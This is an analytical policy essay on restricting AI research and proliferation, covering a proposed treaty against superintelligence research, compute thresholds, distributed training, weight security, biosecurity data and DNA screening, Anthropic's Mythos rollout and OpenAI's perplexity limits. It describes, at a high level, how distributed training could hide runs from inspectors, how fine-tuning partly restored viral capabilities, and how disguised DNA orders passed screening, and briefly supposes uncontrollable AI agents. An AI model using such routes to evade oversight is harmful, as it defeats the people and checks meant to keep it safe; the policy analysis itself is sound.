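The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Act does not require anyone to get permission to publish a method, and it increases disclosure by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Other European laws can affect the publication of a paper, as they did with Ron Fouchier's bird flu research, but no comparable case involving a general AI method is well known.

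China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the Chinese public and exempt organisations that only do research. Its export rules go further than the AI Act because they have restricted some AI methods, such as personalised recommendation, since 2020. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets. This could slow the spread of tacit knowledge, but Chinese laboratories have continued to publish papers and release weights.

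| Measure | Status | What it restricts | Effect on a paper about a training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules | In force | Controlled technology that is not public | None if the authors are free to publish |
| US control on closed weights | Abandoned in May 2025 | Exports of the largest closed models' weights | None |
| Fable and Mythos directive | 12 to 30 June 2026 | Foreign nationals' access to two models | None |
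| US review of frontier models | Terms still secret in October 2026 | When and to whom companies release models | None known |
| EU AI Act | Applies in stages | Models and systems on the market | None |
| China's 2023 rules | In force | AI services for the public | None |

### A treaty against research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Peter Barnett works, wants governments to go much further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, to halt the development of superintelligence for what might be decades. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it before learning how to control it.

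The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of what Epoch AI estimates Kimi K2.5's training used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s in one place would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At an optimistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.

Limits on computing power wear out if methods keep improving. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the rate that the proposal uses. A single H100 could then do what 16 do now after

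ln 16 ÷ ln 3 = 2.5 years.

Inspectors would soon have to watch gaming computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden advances like the transformer, and about different kinds of AI that might need little computing power. At the slower 1.75-fold rate that the history of GPT-2 suggests for small models, the same fall would take five years, so the problem would only be delayed.

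The treaty would therefore restrict research that could bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to enforce. The draft names four kinds:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its capabilities or reduce the computing power it needs
- ways to train models across many scattered sites, or to stay under the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
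- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research and could not fund, teach or publish it. The student in the first section, whose rule halves the compute for a small model, would have to ask the body whether that counts as a dramatic reduction. If it did, she could not post her paper or explain the idea to a class. Each country would also need a secure way for people to report prohibited discoveries they made by accident.

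*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with research restrictions. Whistleblowers could receive rewards, just as the American financial regulator pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Inspectors could interview researchers, and AI programs could read the code of companies such as OpenAI and flag new training methods. Those companies would also submit their papers for review before publication. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, which seems a manageable number to monitor.

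Under one measure, meant to make secret research useless, inspectors would check every large training run for unapproved methods. A group could still invent a method on a few hidden chips, but inspectors would detect it if the group used it on a large monitored cluster. This would work well against companies but much less well against a government with a large secret data centre.

Scher concedes that nobody can reliably find every group with eight H100s, which could have been enough for perhaps a third of the innovations Barnett studied. Scher's reply is that most people obey the law. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its current level, but calls this estimate speculative.

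The value of a 90% cut in research effort depends on how much it would slow progress. If a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the yearly progress on a logarithmic scale, one H100 would take 25 years instead of 2.5 to match 16. But the most determined researchers would probably not be the first to quit, so progress might slow less than that. If it fell only with the square root of effort, one H100 would take eight years. AI agents make the estimate even less certain, because prison sentences don't deter a program, and anyone with the weights and some hidden chips can run many copies. Scher thinks secret data centres would become the main problem once AI can do most of the research.

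The proposed treaty's measures include lie detectors, sting operations, monitoring software on work computers and offices where researchers may not bring a phone. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because it may leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They add that governments already restrict nuclear research, and that narrow powers and international oversight would limit abuse. Their reply depends on the forecast that superintelligence is coming soon. For someone who doubts that forecast, the treaty would give governments these powers immediately in return for protection that people may never need.

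The ban on publishing and teaching would also have to comply with the US Constitution, which a treaty can't override. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, but acknowledge doubts about whether its secrecy rule is constitutional. The Act also covers a much narrower subject than better ways to train AI.

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI and that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They would let people keep using existing models and would encourage research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. Separating this work from general AI research is harder than they suggest, because specialised systems borrow heavily from general ones. AlphaFold, for example, uses a form of the attention mechanism found in language models. Medicine would keep today's general methods but lose those that the restricted research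 would have discovered. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction justifies that loss, and anyone who accepts their estimate of the danger has little reason to disagree.

They also accept that governments are not yet worried enough to sign. They suggest that a government could start at home by regulating the funding and publication of research, since most researchers want legal, paid work. Funding is easier to restrict, because an agency can refuse a grant on its own but would have to persuade a court to forbid a paper. But a researcher who can test an idea for a few hundred dollars may not need a grant.

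## What can be controlled once a method is public?

Once a method is public, governments and companies can still restrict other things people need to do harm with it: large amounts of computing power, the weights of the strongest models, dangerous biological data, and synthetic DNA. Better methods weaken some of these controls much faster than others.

| What is restricted | Who enforces it | Whom it could stop | How better methods weaken it |
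|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale compute | Governments, cloud companies, chip makers | Groups that want to train a frontier model | The same capability needs fewer chips each year |
| Frontier weights | The developer | People who can neither steal nor imitate the model | Other developers release comparable models |
| Hazardous biological data | Funders, databases, laboratories | People who cannot produce the data themselves | Models may learn the same things from less data |
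| Synthetic DNA | DNA companies, sometimes under government rules | People who have to order DNA | Design programs can disguise a sequence |

### Large-scale compute

Compute appeals to regulators because it is physical. Kembery quotes an earlier study's description of it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", and notes that only a few companies make the chips. A regulator can count operations without understanding the training method.

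In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission and assess the risks. A training run of that size would take about 800 H100s a year and cost about $21 million at $3 per chip-hour. Few criminals would attempt it, so the threshold mainly affects companies whose models criminals might later use.

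Better methods would erode a fixed threshold, as they would erode the limits in the proposed treaty. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold a year, regulators would have to lower the threshold to about 4 × 10²² FLOP after five years to keep covering it. Eight H100s can do that much computation in five months, so regulators would then have to supervise university departments. Kembery adds that it is unclear what evidence or procedure regulators would use to adjust a threshold.

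In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes *frontier targets* from *fixed-capability targets*. A rule with a frontier target applies to whichever systems are the most advanced, and those will probably keep needing enormous computers. A rule meant to stop terrorists has to keep a fixed capability out of their reach, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox, and building a system with that capability gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

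Checks on cloud customers have the same limitation. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report large training runs that could help with hacking. The Biden administration never finished the rule. Such checks could catch somebody who openly rents a thousand chips, but they would struggle to single out a customer who rents eight, because thousands of others do the same.

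Chip tracking could help to find smuggled chips, such as a warehouse full of them. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it, allowing for the journey both ways. The Chip Security Act, a bill from 2025, proposed that American exporters build some way of checking location into advanced chips. Toner thinks export controls can realistically limit how many organisations build the largest computing clusters, but are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement.

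### Training over the internet

Developers usually train large models in one place because the chips have to exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends the others a compressed summary of what changed. The sites communicate far less, so ordinary internet connections can be enough.

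Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used such a method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines spread over three continents. The usual estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. With a trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

In 2026 another project trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and let anyone with suitable hardware join the training. The training took roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but only a twentieth of the European threshold.

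So training over the internet works, but neither run was large enough to test the threshold, and neither project was trying to hide. Splitting up a run doesn't change its total FLOP, so a duty to report would still apply. Splitting mainly hides the run from inspectors who look for big data centres. A secret group could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a year with eight H100s at each of a hundred sites, if it lost nothing to slow connections. It would need to own all those sites or trust whoever did, which would be hard for a criminal gang but much easier for a government. Misuse is more likely to come through an open project whose well-meaning volunteers publish a model that anyone can download.

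Compute limits do even less to stop people from inventing methods, because a group with eight H100s could have developed perhaps a third of the innovations Barnett studied.

### Frontier weights

A developer that keeps its weights secret can check who its customers are, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. It can also give some people more access than others. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a programme in which approved security professionals can use Anthropic's models with fewer restrictions.

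This stops people who would misuse a model if they could run it privately but who cannot steal its weights. It doesn't stop everyone who pays for an account, as the thefts by ShinyHunters showed. Even perfect security would leave a developer exposed to distillation, because customers have to see the model's answers. A company can also protect only its own model. Once somebody else releases weights that are about as good, its precautions no longer keep the capability from anyone.

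### Biological data and DNA

General language models learn mostly from ordinary text, but a program that predicts how a mutation changes a virus needs biological data. Withholding a small amount of hazardous data might therefore keep a dangerous ability out of a model without making it much worse at anything else. The Arc Institute tried this with Evo 2, an open model of genetic sequences, by leaving out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants.

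The omission was partly reversible. Other researchers trained the released model further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. On a test of recognising coronavirus mutations that evade immunity, it scored about 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. That ability is weak, but Evo 2's developers could not prevent the extra training because the weights and many viral genomes were already public.

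Limits on data look more promising for measurements that nobody has published yet, such as which mutations help a virus spread. Funders and databases could require researchers to apply for access. This would stop people who have no laboratory in which to repeat the measurements. The protection would weaken if models could predict the same effects from less data. Restricting access would also have a drawback, because the scientists who monitor outbreaks want to know about the same mutations, as they did in the bird flu dispute.

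The need for laboratory tests is a further barrier. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect AI to make scientific ideas almost free while physical tests stay expensive. Laboratory costs can fall, as the price of sequencing a genome did, but the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug has doubled roughly every nine years. The paper is about legitimate science, but the same bottleneck should hinder someone trying to create a new pathogen. It should be less of an obstacle to copying a known virus, because other people have already done the tests.

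Most people who want a particular piece of DNA order it from a company, and many companies screen orders. In 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that do, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that policy. The policy never covered private buyers. Screening is also unreliable. In an FBI-approved test, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent the DNA.

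Screening can stop beginners who need a supplier, but not people who have their own synthesis machine or a supplier that doesn't check orders. Better AI also weakens screening, as happened with the disguised toxins, but the companies could fix most of this. Screening should remain useful longer than a compute threshold because downloading a better model doesn't give anyone DNA.

### The adaptation buffer

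Instead of permanent restriction, Toner proposes using what she calls the *adaptation buffer*, the period between when people can see a dangerous capability coming and when it is widely available. Delaying the release of weights lengthens this period, as do better forecasts or tests that warn defenders sooner. If tests reveal a capability three months before the first model with it goes on sale, and an open-weight equivalent follows seven months after the sale begins, defenders have ten months to adapt.

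They can spend that time on work outside AI. Toner suggests helping the operators of power grids and water systems improve their security, planning for recovery after a large attack, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She stresses that these are illustrations and that she is not an expert in either field. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue similarly in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which AI systems exist and who has them becomes less feasible as more developers can build advanced AI, and that such controls also block useful applications.

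A published method can remove the buffer entirely. Toner notes that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Developers could no longer delay the release of those models, so defenders would have time to prepare only if whoever published the technique warned them beforehand.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the largest attempt so far to give defenders such a head start. On 7 April 2026 the company published a 244-page report on the model but declined to release the model itself to the public, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which gave Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and others access to the model so they could search their software for flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that about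 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined later.

Anthropic's reason was that other models would soon be able to do the same. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes Anthropic's statement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Mythos Preview had found a flaw that everyone had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

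Anthropic itself also searched open-source software for flaws and reported them to its maintainers. The early counts come from Openwall (2026) and the later ones from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, which includes flaws that other Claude models found.

| Open-source software | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
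| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Most of the possible flaws had not reached a maintainer by November, mainly because people have to check them first. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those real. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to write and test each repair. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that some asked Anthropic to slow down.

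Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched about three reported flaws a day, while Anthropic reported 21 a day. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the remaining 4,458 reports, even if no new ones arrived. This estimate overstates the danger because some reports are wrong and others concern trivial flaws, but it also leaves out the time users take to install a patch.

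Companies that used the model on their own programs did better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, and Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found about 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them serious. The counts in the table exclude this kind of work. A head start seems to help most when an organisation has engineers who can change the code.

Some security experts think Anthropic exaggerated its claims about Mythos. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and objects that the company withholds the details outsiders would need to check its claims. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic had claimed progress in two different skills, finding flaws and working out how to exploit them. A model could be exceptional at exploiting flaws but only ordinary at finding them. The UK's AI Security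 Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, which is evidence that it can do more than find bugs.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, is harsher. VulnCheck found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, possibly because the ledger reveals details only after a waiting period. It also says that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports. Those reports came from a newer service that sends them without outside review, so the rejections don't refute the 94% figure, but they do show that maintainers have to check the reports when Anthropic doesn't.

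VulnCheck tracked 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. It treats this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But a successful head start for defenders should also result in few attacks, and attackers never use most known flaws anyway, so the low count doesn't show whether the danger was overstated.

Nobody has established when comparable abilities became widely available. Open-weight models have recently trailed the leading models by six to eight months, which suggests that defenders had about that long before people could download a model with similar abilities. They may have had longer if AISI was right that such lags are a poor guide to Mythos Preview. Eight months was enough time for Mozilla but far too little for most of the open-source projects.

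### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to slow the frontier itself. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* he asked developers to agree on limits that none of them would cross until they could monitor AI systems better. The limits would depend partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i, then over N tokens

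log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 once and 0.125 once would have a log-perplexity of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on a sample of the company's own code, and Microsoft then tested one of its models on the same sample. The third column assumes that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

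| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.82 | 2.3 | – |
| OpenAI model used on open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | Major new results |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but probably transformative |

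He wants agreement soon because he thinks AI could produce rapid improvements in pretraining as early as 2027. Compute thresholds would miss much of that progress, but perplexity would reflect it.

The proposal is still an outline. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify exactly what developers must achieve before they may pass a limit, or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date.

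Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model has a log-perplexity of 0.80 with tokens that average four bytes, and another has 0.90 with tokens that average five. Dividing each score by ln 2 and by the average token length gives 0.29 bits per byte for the first and 0.26 for the second, so the second model predicts the text better despite its worse score. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested using bits per byte for this reason. Companies would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

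A more serious problem, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that perplexity does not measure what happens after pretraining. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed GPT-5.2, despite all the progress in reasoning between the two. It would also allow most of what small groups do, since they usually take a model that somebody else has pretrained and teach it something new.

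### Would such limits bind small groups?

In Toner's terms, Pachocki's limit is a frontier target. No small group can afford to pretrain a model anywhere near it, so at first the agreement would affect them only indirectly. The large laboratories would stop producing stronger models for them to distil, stop showing that new things are possible, and probably publish fewer methods that work at large scale.

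Suppose the first forbidden level takes 10²⁷ FLOP today and a small group can afford 10²⁴. If methods improve sixfold a year, the group can reach the forbidden level in 3.9 years. If the pause slows improvement to threefold a year, the group needs 6.3 years. The agreement would delay the group by 2.4 years, but after that it would hold back only the companies that had signed.

A richer developer that had not signed would get there much earlier. The best open-weight developers are months behind, and if one of them refused to stop, it could pass the limit and publish the weights. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* raises the question of whether they would accept a shared cap at all. The signatories' lead would also shrink while the limit held, giving each of them more reason to break the agreement. Governments could make it last longer by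 controlling large clusters of chips, where compute limits work best. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has reproduced a statement that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of the whole frontier.

The proposal also gave competitors useful information. OpenAI admitted that its scores help them see where OpenAI stands. A rival now knows roughly how good a pretrained model was when it began to solve famous mathematical problems, and can judge how much its own models still have to improve.

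### Who holds the controls

All these measures let somebody decide who may use what. The organisations Anthropic chose to get Mythos Preview first included some of the richest companies in the world. A limit agreed among the largest laboratories could protect their position as well as the public, especially if governments enforced it against newcomers. The June directive showed that a government can also cut off a model's users at short notice and with little explanation.

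Enforcement also tends to grow. The Knight First Amendment Institute points to nuclear weapons, whose control required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Those controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. A regime that had to keep a fixed AI capability from everyone forever would have no such bottleneck and would end up searching ordinary people's computers.

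Toner accepts this objection to permanent controls but replies that temporary ones are different. Delaying the release of weights by a year or two doesn't require anyone to inspect private homes, and most of the defensive work she proposes, such as vaccines and better network security, restricts nobody. DNA screening also leaves people free to use any model they like. Refusing all controls also does harm, partly to people who have no say in what developers release, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals attack.

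Toner's reply works only if temporary restrictions end and the right people get access in the meantime. Anthropic said in May that it would make models of this class generally available once it had strong enough safeguards, and Anthropic itself would judge when they were strong enough. Glasswing partly met the second condition, since it included open-source projects and grew beyond its first partners. Toner also limits her argument to misuse. If the danger is an AI system that nobody can control, she is much less confident that society could adapt in time.
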